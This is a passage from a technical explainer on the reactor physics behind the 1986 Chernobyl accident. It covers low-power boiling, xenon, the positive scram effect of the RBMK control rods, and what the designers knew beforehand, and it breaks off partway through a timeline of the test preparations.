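The amount of steam also depends on how hot the water is when it enters the core. At full power, water enters at about 270°C and boils at about 284°C. This gap of about 14°C, called subcooling, exists because steam that has passed through the turbines condenses and returns as cooler feedwater, which mixes with the hot water circulating through the reactor. When power falls, the reactor makes less steam, so less feedwater returns and the water entering the core is closer to boiling.

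Minutes before the accident, the water entering the pumps was at 280.8°C on one side of the reactor and 283.2°C on the other, according to Annex II of the IAEA's report. According to Annex I, the water entering the core was 3°C below its boiling point, and the IAEA's advisers thought it might already have been at its boiling point.

Those few degrees mattered because the reactor was heating the water so little. It was producing 200 megawatts, and the pumps were moving 56,000 cubic metres of water an hour, or about 11,600 kilograms a second. Each kilogram therefore received about 17 kilojoules on its way up, enough to warm it by a little over 3 degrees. If the heat was spread evenly, the water began to boil only after travelling more than nine-tenths of the way through the core. This agrees with the commission's finding that there was steam only in the upper part.

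Suppose the power rises by 200 megawatts before the inlet temperature can change. Each kilogram of water receives twice as much heat and starts to boil a little below the middle of the core, so the boiling boundary drops by more than 3 metres. At full power, boiling starts about a quarter of the way up, and an extra 200 megawatts lowers the boundary by only about 10 centimetres. The lower boundary also brings steam closer to the layer where it has the largest effect, which was about 2.3 metres above the bottom in Sehgal and Balygin's calculations for the Lithuanian reactor.

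The reactor also had more water left to boil at low power. At 200 megawatts, almost all of the reactivity from complete voiding, about +4β, was still to come, compared with about two-thirds at full power.

### Did the extra pumps make things worse?

Unit 4 normally ran six main pumps. During the test it ran all eight, which raised the total flow about 17% above normal. More water carrying the same heat contains less steam, so the extra pumps contributed to the low steam share. The commission nevertheless regarded the low power as the main cause, and the arithmetic supports this. Going from 3,200 to 200 megawatts divides the steam share by 16, while the extra flow divides it by only about 1.2. Similar conditions could have arisen during any power reduction.

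Specialists disagreed about how the flow of water through the fuel channels affected stability. In a 1980 study, the institute that designed the reactor listed higher flow among the factors that worsened the reactor's behaviour. The commission, which cited that study, thought the extra pumps had "if anything hindered" the runaway, but asked for more analysis.

Both views may be correct, because the effect of higher flow depends on how much steam is already present. With more flow, an extra megawatt adds a smaller share of steam, which weakens the void's response. The channel also starts with a smaller share of steam, which strengthens the response because the first steam adds the most void. In the simple formula, higher flow strengthens the response overall when the outlet mixture is more than about 5% steam and weakens it below that. A 17% increase in flow would strengthen the void's response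 to an extra megawatt by about 7% at full power and weaken it by about 11% at 200 megawatts.

That calculation leaves out the control rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the extra flow reduced the void, which lowered reactivity, so operators had to withdraw more absorbers to keep the reactor running. The water then did more of the core's neutron absorption, so losing it would add more reactivity. The extra flow may therefore have slightly reduced the steam produced per megawatt while increasing its effect on reactivity.

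Hot inlet water also made the core sensitive to the pumps. If water is close to boiling when it enters a pump, vapour can form inside (cavitation) and reduce or stop the flow. Any loss of flow would quickly have produced more steam in the core. Later studies by the pumps' designers and others concluded that the pumps did not cavitate, although their margin against it had become small.

### How a fall in power raised the void coefficient

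A fall in power also raised the void coefficient, which this section has so far treated as constant. The coefficient rose because operators had to withdraw control rods to replace lost reactivity. Xenon caused part of this loss, and *Nuclear Engineering International* names two other causes, the drop in steam content and the cooling of the graphite.

The graphite's temperature coefficient was +6 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, so cooling it by 100°C would remove 0.6% of reactivity, or 1.2β. The 211 control rods were worth at least 10.5% in total, or about 0.05% each on average. Offsetting the graphite's cooling would mean withdrawing about 12 average rods, compared with a normal margin of 26 to 30. The fuel would also cool, which would restore some reactivity.

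Removing rods raises the void coefficient. The designers' 1980 study also reported that a lower reactivity margin shifts every reactivity coefficient except the fuel's in the positive direction. Low power therefore increased both the void coefficient and the amount of void per megawatt, the two factors in the steam term, while the opposing fuel term stayed about the same. According to the World Nuclear Association, at the time of the accident the void coefficient "overwhelmed the other components of the power coefficient".

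### A core in loosely connected parts

A power coefficient describes the whole core, but the RBMK's core did not behave as a single unit at low power. According to calculations that Shteynberg's commission cited in the IAEA's Annex I, a layer of the 7-metre-high core could sustain a chain reaction by itself if it was between 0.7 and 2 metres thick, depending on its condition. Two such layers could exist in the same core, one near the top and one near the bottom, with little effect on each other.

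Xenon helped to separate the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core. Neutrons are most numerous in the middle of the core before power is reduced, so most of the xenon builds up there after the reduction and suppresses the chain reaction more than at the ends. In Unit 4 this produced two power peaks, the higher one in the upper part of the core. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the chain reactions in the two halves were almost independent just before the accident.

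The RBMK core was loosely coupled, so a small shift in reactivity towards one half could move much of the power with it. In a tightly coupled core, neutrons from the rest of the core would limit such a local change. The 1980 study warned that at low power the output at one point could exceed ten times the core's average. A reactor with a total output of only 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power, could then have spots producing more than 60% as much heat as the average spot at full power.

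Uneven power also changed how effective each control rod was. A rod absorbs more neutrons where there are more of them, and according to the same study, rods near a peak were tens of times as effective as rods far away. The reactor's overall coefficients could also change as the neutrons shifted and the flow of water among the channels changed. A calculation that assumed the usual pattern of power, including the one in the table above, would miss these changes.

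### Controlling the reactor without signals from inside

At low power, operators had the least information about how power was distributed in the core, though they needed it most. The RBMK had two control systems. One measured the distribution across the core between 10 and 120% of full power, and total power between 5 and 120%. The other used detectors inside the core to regulate local areas automatically, but only above 10%, or 320 megawatts. At 200 megawatts, the operators could follow the reactor's total power but had no usable readings of its distribution.

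At low power, the operators had to rely on detectors in the shielding tank around the side of the core, which gave no signal for its central part. The detectors were all at mid-height, so they could not show how much power came from the top of the core and how much from the bottom. In Unit 4, xenon had depressed the power at mid-height, so the detectors were level with the least active part of the core.

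Operators used the same outside detectors when starting up the reactor. Shteynberg's commission considered this "blind" control acceptable to some extent at startup, because there was no xenon and operators could follow a distribution that specialists had calculated in advance. The calculated distribution no longer applied in a reactor full of unevenly spread xenon. The IAEA's advisers noted that operators had little or no experience of these conditions, in which they might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

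### A range that nobody had analysed

The commission concluded that low power levels were the most dangerous, "no matter how paradoxical it may seem", and that the design documents contained no safety analysis of them. The finding seems paradoxical because a reactor at low power produces less heat and is further from its thermal limits. The commission found no calculations of reactivity coefficients below half of full power, and inferred that the designers expected no dangerous behaviour at low power. The designers had also set no minimum power. Their own institute had described several of the relevant effects in 1980, so the omission was partly a failure to work out their combined effect.

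In 1986 the IAEA's advisers reported that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. They withdrew this claim in 1992, saying that it was based on what Soviet experts had told them and that no such rule had existed, though there should have been one. The planners had intended to run the test at 700 megawatts or more. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700, but said nobody had done the studies needed to confirm this. The estimate in the table gives a positive power coefficient at 700 megawatts too, and that level is below the 30% limit (960 megawatts) in *Nuclear Engineering International*. A test at 700 megawatts would still have avoided some other problems, such as the loss of signals from inside the core.

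The procedures sometimes required low power. After certain grid faults or an automatic power reduction, operators had to bring the reactor down to the 200 to 300 megawatts that the plant itself consumed, and no rule limited how long it could stay there. According to the commission, if a reactor at full power with an authorised margin of 26 rods went through such a reduction, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods within about an hour, even if the staff made no mistakes. Trying to shut the reactor down could then have caused the same accident.

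## How could inserting the shutdown rods raise the power?

In an RBMK, a scram (an emergency shutdown) sent the control rods down into the core from above to stop the reaction. If many of the rods started fully withdrawn, they could add reactivity as they began to move, before they removed any. Engineers call this a positive scram. Like the void effect, it depended on the state of the core.

### The rod and the water beneath it

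Each rod had a boron carbide absorber section. A 4.5-metre graphite follower, also called the displacer, hung below it on a telescopic link. The follower made the rod more effective because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than the water it displaced.

The displacer was shorter than the 7-metre core. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the absorber was just above the core and the displacer was centred vertically in the core, with 1.25 metres of water above the displacer and 1.25 metres below.

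A 1965 draft design had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core. According to Annex I of the IAEA's report, the final design cut most absorbers to 5 metres. Shteynberg's commission objected that such rods could leave uncovered a layer of the core thick enough to sustain its own chain reaction. Of Unit 4's 211 rods, 24 were short rods that entered from below, and 12 used for automatic regulation had no displacer. That left about 175 that could push water out of the bottom of the core.

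### The first three seconds

The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second. After one second, a rod that started at the top had made three changes in its channel. The effect of each change depends on its position, because the effect of absorption on reactivity is weighted roughly by the square of the local neutron flux (the density of neutrons multiplied by their speed). The last column of the table gives each position's share of the total weight, assuming that the flux forms half a sine wave that peaks at mid-height.

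| Change in the channel | Position | Effect on reactivity | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorber replaces water | Top 0.4 m | Lowers it | 0.1% |
| Water replaces graphite | 1.25 to 1.65 m below the top | Lowers it | 4.2% |
| Graphite replaces water | 0.85 to 1.25 m above the bottom | Raises it | 2.4% |

The second and third changes are the same swap in opposite directions. In an arch-shaped profile, the second has the larger effect because it happens nearer the middle, so together they lower reactivity. The absorber lowers it further, though only slightly at first, because there are few neutrons at the top edge of the core. Inserting the rod therefore lowers reactivity from the start, but slowly.

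After about three seconds, the displacer has pushed out the last of the water at the bottom, but the graphite stays there. The absorber's tip is still less than a fifth of the way down.

### Why two peaks reversed the effect

Xenon in the middle of the core can split the neutron flux into an upper and a lower peak, leaving the two halves almost independent. Suppose the first movement of the rods removes 0.6β of reactivity from the upper half and adds 0.3β to the lower half. In a tightly coupled core with equal halves, the two effects average to −0.15β and power falls. If the halves exchange almost no neutrons, power falls in the upper half but rises in the lower half as it would in a reactor with a reactivity of +0.3β.

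Total power may dip first, while the upper half of the core loses more than the lower half gains. In Annex II, three Soviet computer models of Unit 4 showed reactivity falling for about a second, before the power shifted towards the bottom of the core and reactivity rose. Shteynberg's commission called this the "rocker" effect.

In a companion paper to their study of the void effect, Chan and Dastur (1989) tested how much the result depended on the exact flux profile. They found that a scram added reactivity whenever the profile was concave, with a dip in the middle, and removed it whenever the profile was convex. The amount added hardly changed over a wide range of concave shapes. They concluded that the scram in Unit 4 probably added some reactivity unless a significant number of absorbers were in the core to keep the profile convex.

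Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, found a similar reversal using a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with control rods. When the rods began to move down from their upper limit, the multiplication factor k fell by 0.34% without xenon but rose by 0.40% with xenon in the upper half of the block.

Rods that were already partly inserted counteracted the effect. If the absorber's tip was 1.25 metres or more inside the core, the displacer had already cleared the water from the bottom of the channel, and further insertion moved absorber into a region with more neutrons. A letter written before the accident, available in an unofficial translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, describes a test of this. Dropping 24 emergency rods alone added 0.03β of reactivity at first. When the partly inserted rods fell as well, the engineers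 saw no rise.

### How much reactivity could it add?

These results allow two rough estimates. If 24 rods added 0.03β and the effect grew in proportion to their number, 175 rods would add about 0.2β. The second estimate starts from the 0.40% that Mercier and colleagues calculated, which equals about 0.8β with β at 0.5%. Two of their nine channels held rods, whereas rods with displacers occupied about one channel in eleven in the reactor. Adjusting for this difference gives about 0.3β. Neither estimate accounts for the actual profile in Unit 4.

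In *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) examined several of the uncertainties using Monte Carlo models, which follow the random paths of many simulated neutrons. They varied the distribution of burnup along the channels, the displacer model, the conditions in the control channels and the rod positions. They concluded that the positive scram played "only a minor role in the reactivity balance" compared with boiling.

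That conclusion fits an addition of 0.2 or 0.3β, compared with about +4β from boiling all the water. It does not make the positive scram harmless, because a small addition can start the boiling. At +0.33β, the prompt neutrons alone raise power by half almost at once:

1 / (1 − 0.33) = 1.5

In a reactor at 200 megawatts, that is an extra 100 megawatts. Feedback from this increase would add another 0.06 to 0.19β of reactivity once the heat reached the water, by the estimates in the previous section, and power would rise further. The IAEA's advisers judged that the scram was probably a decisive contributory factor in the accident, and it could have been one even if it added only a small share of the total reactivity.

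The size of the effect also remains uncertain because it depends strongly on the initial power profile. D'Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, simulated the first seconds of the scram with a three-dimensional code. When the simulation started from a profile close to the one the plant's computer had recorded about two minutes earlier, the positive scram was too weak to explain the alarms that followed within seconds. It could explain them if the power distribution in the lower part of the core had become more distorted during those two minutes.

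### Eighteen seconds

A fully withdrawn rod took 18 seconds to reach the bottom because the channels were narrow and the cooling water inside them slowed its fall. The emergency rods were no faster than the others. Staff could reassign a rod from emergency to manual use, so the two groups differed mostly in name.

A rod moves only 1.2 metres in three seconds and takes 18 seconds to insert, which is too slow to stop a power rise once reactivity exceeds +1β. To prevent the rise, the rods would have to remove reactivity as soon as they began to move. Fully withdrawn rods could not do this even without their design fault, because their absorber first had to pass through the edge of the core, where it had little effect.

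Soviet specialists told the IAEA in 1986 that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. Shteynberg's commission called this mistaken. A large number helps if the rods start at different depths, because some then act immediately. But if nearly all start at the top, they push graphite into the bottom of the core during the same three seconds.

### Thirty rods, fifteen rods, seven rods

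Calculations after the accident tied the scram's effect to the operating reactivity margin. In Annex I, the commission reported the results for three margins:

- At about 30 rods, the scram strongly reduced reactivity. The calculation assumed roughly 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 metres into the core.
- At about 15 rods, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds.
- At 7 rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

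According to the IAEA's data, all the rods together had a worth of at least 10.5%, or about 21β. With a margin of 15, the system had therefore delivered less than a twentieth of its total effect after a third of its insertion time. The rules required immediate shutdown at that same margin, so the system was already weak when operators were supposed to use it. With a margin of 7, the absorber tips of fully withdrawn rods would have travelled more than 3 metres before the net effect turned negative.

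Annex II plots curves for similar margins, but its curve for 30 rods is for the redesigned rods that plants installed after the accident, so part of the improvement it shows between 15 and 30 comes from the better rods. For the original rods at a margin of 30, the evidence is the commission's description, which gives no value in β.

### Why a count of rods was a poor measure

The operating reactivity margin measures how much reactivity the rods are already suppressing, whereas a scram depends on how much more they can remove in the next few seconds. A fully inserted rod adds one whole rod to the margin but contributes nothing to a scram, because it cannot be inserted any further.

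Two cores with the same margin can respond differently to a scram. Suppose each has 175 long rods and, for simplicity, that a rod counts toward the margin in proportion to its depth. The first core has 15 rods fully inserted and 160 fully withdrawn. The second has 75 rods inserted 1.4 metres, a fifth of the way, and 100 fully withdrawn. Both have a margin of 15. When a scram begins, 160 rods in the first core push graphite into the bottom, and no long rod can absorb strongly at once. In the second core, 75 rods begin to lower reactivity immediately, and only 100 push graphite into the bottom.

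The count also changes with the power profile, even if no rod moves. The commission counted 100 rods at 1.4 metres as about 30 equivalent rods. In a flat profile, the same rods would count as 20. In the arch-shaped profile used above, they would count as only 5, because the top of the core would contain so few neutrons. For Unit 4's core just before the accident, a calculation with a standard profile gave a margin of 1.9 rods, while one with the recorded profile gave 6 to 8.

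Limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods would have addressed the positive scram more directly, but only if the limit was low enough. Before the accident, the chief design engineer proposed a maximum of 150, with the remaining rods inserted at least half a metre. The commission calculated that this would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5.

Operators could not easily follow the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a full cycle of measurements. The protection system did not use the result, so a low margin could not trigger an automatic shutdown.

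### One cause for both failures

Withdrawing rods made a runaway more likely and the shutdown system less able to stop one. It made a runaway more likely by raising the void coefficient, which Chan and Dastur had linked to the number of absorber rods in the core. At the rate of 0.03 to 0.04β per rod estimated earlier, a fall in the margin from 30 rods to 7 would raise the effect of complete voiding by 0.7 to 0.9β. This probably understates the change, since each rod has a larger effect when few are left. The same fall in the margin changed the reactivity added by a scram from strongly negative to positive for eight seconds.

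Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual reasoning about layers of protection fails here because it assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose a reactor spends 1% of its time in a state where power could run away, and its shutdown system is ineffective 1% of the time. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide 0.01% of the time. If the same withdrawn rods cause both, they coincide 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

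The IAEA's advisers traced the problem to the number of jobs the rods had. Operators used them to regulate power and even out its distribution, but the rods also had to hold down the void coefficient and shut the reactor down in an emergency. In normal conditions, one arrangement of the rods could do all of this. When xenon built up, operators had to pull rods out to keep the reactor running, even though the last two jobs required those rods to be in the core.

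The staff knew about only part of this conflict. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and other RBMK plants understood the limits of 26 and 15 rods as a way to control the power distribution. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the operators, but the commission read the operating procedures the same way. According to Dyatlov, the reactor's documentation did not mention that a low margin could cause the emergency protection to raise the power.

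## What did the designers claim, and what had been measured before 1986?

The RBMK's designers calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if it lost its cooling water. By 1986, measurements at several plants had cast doubt on this, and newer calculations had contradicted it. Engineers had also discovered the positive scram. But nobody had worked out how a reactor with old fuel would behave at low power, or what would happen if several of its weaknesses appeared together.

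### A curve that ended in shutdown

The most serious accident the safety systems had to handle was a rupture of a pressure header, a large pipe that carries water from the main pumps towards the fuel channels. The designers calculated how reactivity would change in this accident as the water in the core became less dense. In their calculation, reactivity first rose to +2β, then fell and became negative as the density approached zero, so the chain reaction would stop even if the control rods did nothing.

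In Annex I of the IAEA's report, Shteynberg's commission wrote that calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a different result. In those calculations, reactivity rose to +5β when steam replaced all the water, and the reactor's power rose uncontrollably. Annex II, which the design institute helped to write, plots the design curve next to the actual one, so the designers' side accepted that the design curve was wrong.

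Ordinary operation could not easily have exposed the error. Both curves rise at first, so an engineer who added a little steam would have seen reactivity increase, as either curve predicted. The plants' figure of +5β was extrapolated from small changes like this, so someone who trusted the design curve could still believe that reactivity would start to fall once the channels were nearly dry.

The design curve was worrying even if correct. Its peak of +2β is twice the level at which power becomes uncontrollable. With β at 0.5%, power at the peak would multiply by 2.7 every fifth of a second, and the fuel would have to heat up by more than 800°C to cancel the added reactivity. The reactor would therefore come through the accident safely only if the rods held reactivity down as the water thinned, or if the water thinned so fast that the peak was very brief.

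Because the curve ended below zero, the designers did not consider how to shut the reactor down after a leak. They designed the emergency rods to offset boiling in a cold reactor and the collapse of steam as the fuel cooled, with an allowance for stuck rods. After the accident, a Soviet institute calculated that a leak through an opening more than 300 millimetres wide could have caused an equally serious accident in Unit 4, given its condition just before the test.

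### Did the designers expect a positive coefficient?

The IAEA's report gives two accounts of what the designers believed. The agency's advisers wrote in the main text that the design documents gave a negative void coefficient both for a fresh core and for steady refuelling. The commission wrote in Annex I that the designers had foreseen from the beginning that the coefficient would be high and positive at steady refuelling.

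The term may mean different things in the two accounts. The advisers referred to the part of Annex II that contains the design curve. On that curve, a little extra steam raises reactivity but complete voiding lowers it, so the void effect could be called negative based on the end of the curve or positive based on the slope near the working point. Annex II also lists a positive coefficient at the working point among Unit 4's design characteristics, although that value may have been updated after the accident.

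The advisers say the designers assumed that the void coefficient was benign and that measurements in the 1970s proved them wrong. According to the commission, the designers expected an unfavourable coefficient but assumed that its consequences would be benign. They intended the reactor to stay stable with a void coefficient between −3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and +9.6 × 10⁻⁴. Annex I does not give the unit of steam for this range. If the values are per percentage point of void, the range includes every value later measured at the plants, even +5β.

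The commission's account seems more likely, since it gives a design reason for the positive value and fits the rising part of the curve. Muellner (2019) gives much the same history in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*. The designers wanted a negative power coefficient, accepted a positive void coefficient in some conditions, and were convinced the effect was limited. The regulator accepted their calculation.

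In August 1986, unnamed analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* offered a less charitable theory. They speculated that the designers must have known about the void effect when they chose the fuel's enrichment, and may have knowingly given up some safety to reduce costs. The commission later confirmed that the wish to save money influenced the design. But designers who trusted their curve would have believed that the reactor could survive a major loss of water. They may have knowingly accepted a reactor that was harder to control without realising that it could also explode.

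### A rule that called for proof

The Soviet nuclear safety regulations of 1974, NSR-04-74, did not forbid a positive power coefficient. Article 3.2.2 called it desirable for the coefficient not to be positive under any operating conditions. If it was positive under any of them, the reactor's safety in steady operation, transients and emergencies had to be "guaranteed in the design and explicitly proved".

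To know whether they owed this proof, the designers needed the sign of the power coefficient at every power level and in every state of the core. The high-power measurements alone triggered the requirement, because the power coefficient was slightly positive in cores with a void coefficient of about +5β. The commission found no proof of safety for full power, for lower levels, or for transients and accidents, and concluded that the design violated the article. The design documents contained no safety analysis of the void coefficient, so each plant ran with whatever value its own refuelling scheme produced.

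In Annex II of the IAEA's report, Abagyan's group defended the designers on this point, writing that Unit 4 followed the codes in force in the late 1960s and early 1970s and that the authorities had approved the design in the normal way. The basic reactor design dated from 1967, and nobody revised it for later units. But a resolution of July 1975 obliged the designers of Chernobyl's second stage, which included Unit 4, to observe the 1974 regulations. Those regulations also required designers to list every departure from the rules in the plant's safety report, and the report for the second stage listed none.

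Three state supervisory bodies approved that safety report between January and May 1975. One of them, the committee for nuclear power safety, belonged to the ministry in charge of the reactor's design until 1984, so its approval is weak evidence that anyone independent had checked the designers' claim.

### Measurements from half power upwards

All the coefficient data the commission reported came from power levels above 50%. Its bibliography lists one apparent exception, a 1974 report from the Leningrad plant that estimated the void coefficient during operation at 45% of full power with main pumps disconnected. The first Leningrad reactor had started up only the year before, so its fuel was still fairly new. The report extended the evidence to slightly lower power but did not cover a core with old fuel and few absorbers.

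The designers intended the reactor to run at constant output, so measuring at high power made sense. But they also built the protection system to keep the reactor running after most faults. According to their documents, the system would drop all the rods only if the plant lost its power supply completely. After any other fault, it would lower the reactor's power in a controlled way, if necessary to the level of the plant's own consumption, and hold it there. The commission objected that this put electricity supply ahead of nuclear safety. The design also meant that a fault could take the reactor out of the range in which engineers had measured its coefficients.

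The staff at Chernobyl had measured values only for high power. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the plant's nuclear safety department measured the fast power coefficient close to full power, where it was negative, and that operators used the results in their everyday work. The latest value before the accident was −1.7 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt. The rough estimates given earlier for 200 megawatts are between +6 × 10⁻⁴ and +19 × 10⁻⁴, at least three times as large and opposite in sign. At low power, operators who relied on the measured value would have expected the reactor to damp a disturbance that it would amplify.

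Part of the gap had a technical cause. Calculating how an RBMK behaves during a transient requires a three-dimensional model of how the neutrons, heat and water change together. The commission noted that Soviet computers were outdated and that such models first appeared shortly before the accident, which helps explain why nobody had analysed the transients properly. It is a poor excuse for keeping the design curve, because calculations in 1980 had already given +5β.

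### From the Leningrad accident to the 1980 study

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The commission found this unconvincing and blamed the reactor's design, although it acknowledged that the staff had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The IAEA's advisers concluded that, in retrospect, the accident had shown that local reactivity feedback could damage the reactor.

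The limited damage may have made the Leningrad accident easier to dismiss. Abagyan's group described two incidents, probably including this one, in which a local power tilt and an interruption of the coolant flow almost completely destroyed a channel and its fuel. The neighbouring channels survived both times. Some specialists later regarded the Leningrad accident as a precursor to Chernobyl.

Within six weeks, the design institute had produced a document on reducing the void coefficient. In May 1976, the ministry in charge of the design set up a commission to prepare basic data for future plants and refine the RBMK's safety rules. Its founding resolution listed unsolved problems with accidents that interrupted the water supply, including the extra reactivity from the void effect.

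The same resolution recorded that the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to offset the positive void effect after a pipe rupture. According to the design curve, the reactor would shut itself down in that accident. So by 1976 the institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, was no longer willing to rely on the curve. The 1976 commission recommended that the Kurchatov Institute and the design institute test whether the emergency protection was adequate, and speed up their calculations and experiments on sharp rises in steam.

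The plants received richer fuel and better local control of the power distribution. According to Dyatlov in Nuclear Engineering International, they also received their limits on the reactivity margin after the Leningrad accident. The faster shutdown system came only after 1986. Neither the people in charge of operating other RBMKs nor the staff at Chernobyl knew the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

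In 1980 the design institute studied the reactor's behaviour during transients at Chernobyl. It warned about low power, coolant flow and the reactivity margin. It also reported that burnup eventually turned the total coefficient from negative to positive, and that boiling in the control rods' separate cooling circuit would increase reactivity too.

The designers therefore knew the direction of most of the effects that later mattered, but there is little sign that they knew how large the danger was. Specialists used the 1980 study when they analysed the safety of Chernobyl's planned third stage. The safety report for that stage, which both institutes approved in 1983, still allowed a reactor to run below the normal minimum of 26 rods for up to three days with the chief engineer's permission. It forbade operation only below 10 rods, a looser limit than the 15 in Unit 4's operating procedures.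 Those who set that limit would hardly have chosen it if they had calculated what a scram would do at such a margin.

Some of what the designers knew never reached the operating instructions. Dyatlov quoted N. A. Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, as writing that absorbers in the fuel channels kept the void effect under control in reactors with 2% fuel, and that running without them made the reactor uncontrollable. Dollezhal said the operating instructions strictly specified these absorbers. Dyatlov replied that the instructions did not require them, and Unit 4 had only one absorber left in April 1986. Absorbers were routinely removed at every RBMK, which supports Dyatlov's reply.

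### The positive scram in 1983

Engineers measured the positive scram in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The commissions supervising the two startups proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the control rods, redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them, and cooling the rod channels with only a thin film of water.

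On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute sent a letter describing how the effect could become dangerous. If a plant switched off one of its two turbines and the reactor's power fell to 50%, xenon would reduce the margin and distort the power distribution along the height of the core, and a scram could then add reactivity. The institute warned that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It asked the designers to change the rods, to study transients and accidents using the rods' measured characteristics, and to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods until they had done both.

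The chief design engineer responded in February 1984 by proposing a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods and informing every RBMK plant, but the limit never entered the operating procedures. In December 1984, a government science council approved a programme to bring the RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but the council's expert commissions had overlooked some of the characteristics that later contributed to the accident.

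In February 1977 the chief design engineer had already proposed a possible remedy, which was that a scram should also drive the short rods into the core from below, where the long rods' graphite added reactivity. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received this change. The commission presented the proposal as a response to the positive scram, which would mean that the designers suspected the effect six years before the startup tests. It also wrote that nobody had foreseen the effect at the design stage. The designers may have discovered it on paper between the design stage and 1977, or they may have had another reason for the proposal.

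The IAEA's advisers explained the inaction by saying there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the positive scram mattered would never occur.

### Was the evidence missing or ignored?

If the designers had measured a large positive void coefficient, discovered the positive scram and received proposals to correct both, one could object that the accident happened because people ignored evidence. It would then be a lesson about secrecy and weak regulation, not about whether tests cover every condition in which a system operates.

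The commission stressed that all the faults of the control and protection system were known before the accident, and judged that the Kurchatov Institute's 1983 proposals might have prevented it. Within a month and a half of the accident, the authorities announced extra absorbers, a higher margin and a new upper stop that kept the long rods 1.2 metres inside the core. They could hardly have acted so fast unless they already knew what was wrong.

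Before the accident, the designers knew which changes would make the reactor safer, but nobody had calculated how large the changes needed to be. The first plan called for 30 additional absorbers per reactor, and the authorities later raised the number to 80. They also doubled the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30.

The table separates what engineers had found by April 1986 from what they had not examined.

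| Property | Found before the accident | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Void coefficient | As high as +5.3β with old fuel, above half power | Old fuel at low power, or during transients |
| Fast power coefficient | From negative to slightly positive, above half power | Its value below half power |
| Positive scram | Measured in two new reactors during startup | Its size with old fuel, heavy xenon and a low margin |
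| Power distribution at low power | Local peaks more than ten times the average | How such peaks would combine with a scram and with boiling |

The findings could each seem tolerable because they came from different cores. The positive scram appeared in new reactors, which had fresh fuel, no xenon and a negative void coefficient, so boiling would have opposed any rise in power. The large void coefficients came from reactors with old fuel at high power, where extra power produced little extra void. In Unit 4 in April 1986, a scram could add reactivity in a core where boiling would add much more. No measurement covered that combination. The Kurchatov Institute came closest in its letter, but the example it gave stopped at half power, and the institute asked for the analysis that would have covered the rest.

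Dyatlov's testimony supports this distinction. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the designers apparently knew about the fault in the rods but did not have a "clear notion" of it, since their inaction would otherwise be hard to understand. Dyatlov had gone to prison for the accident and had a strong motive to claim that the designers fully understood the danger, so his concession is credible.

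No analysis supported the belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. To justify it, the designers would have had to work out which combinations of power, xenon and rod positions the reactor could reach. The commission's example of an automatic power reduction suggests that the answer would have alarmed them. People dismissed the evidence they had partly because nobody had examined the conditions in which it mattered.

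The objection still holds for the void coefficient at high power. Engineers measured the coefficient repeatedly within their chosen test range and found it large enough to make the reactor hard to control. Testing a wider range would not have helped with that result, because the designers had no procedure requiring them to revise the safety analysis when a measurement was inconsistent with it.

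## How did the test of 26 April 1986 combine these conditions?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, Unit 4 was running at low power with old fuel, heavy xenon poisoning and very few control rods in its core. It reached this state while the staff were preparing to test an emergency power supply. Engineers at Chernobyl had run similar tests three times before without an accident.

### What was the test for?

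The designers had planned for an accident in which a large pipe broke and the plant lost power from the grid. The reactor would need cooling water immediately, but the plant's diesel generators took time to start. In 1976 the chief design engineer proposed using the turbines until the diesels started. A turbine and its generator keep spinning for a while after the steam stops, and during this rundown the generator could power the pumps.

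The rundown became part of the emergency cooling system's design, but no one tested it in Unit 4 before that unit entered service in December 1983. In Annex I of the IAEA's report, Shteynberg's commission wrote that such tests should be part of the checks before commercial operation. Engineers had tested the rundown in Unit 3 in 1982 and found that the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tested improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the voltage still fell too quickly in 1985, so the 1986 test was meant to try new voltage regulators.

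The earlier tests gave little reason to expect a safe outcome in 1986. Engineers judged them by the generator's output, which does not show how a reactor responds at low power with old fuel and few rods. When Unit 3 was tested in 1982, for example, it had been running for only about a year and would still have held many of its additional absorbers.

Dyatlov, who wrote the 1986 test programme, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that during routine shutdowns operators had sometimes seen alarms for high or fast-rising power just after a scram. They could not explain the alarms, so they treated them as false. Some were probably real, caused by positive scrams in which power soon stopped rising. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute complained in 1987 that the ministry running the plants had taken too little notice of such signals.

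### Twenty-four hours of preparation

The times and values below come from the two Soviet annexes, except for the midnight row, which comes from Dyatlov's 1991 account in Nuclear Engineering International. A dash means there is no recorded value.

| Time | Power | Reactivity margin | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | 31 rods | Staff begin reducing power |
| 03:47 | 1,600 MW | – | Reactor reaches half power |
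| 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 rods | Margin is below the shutdown limit of 15 |
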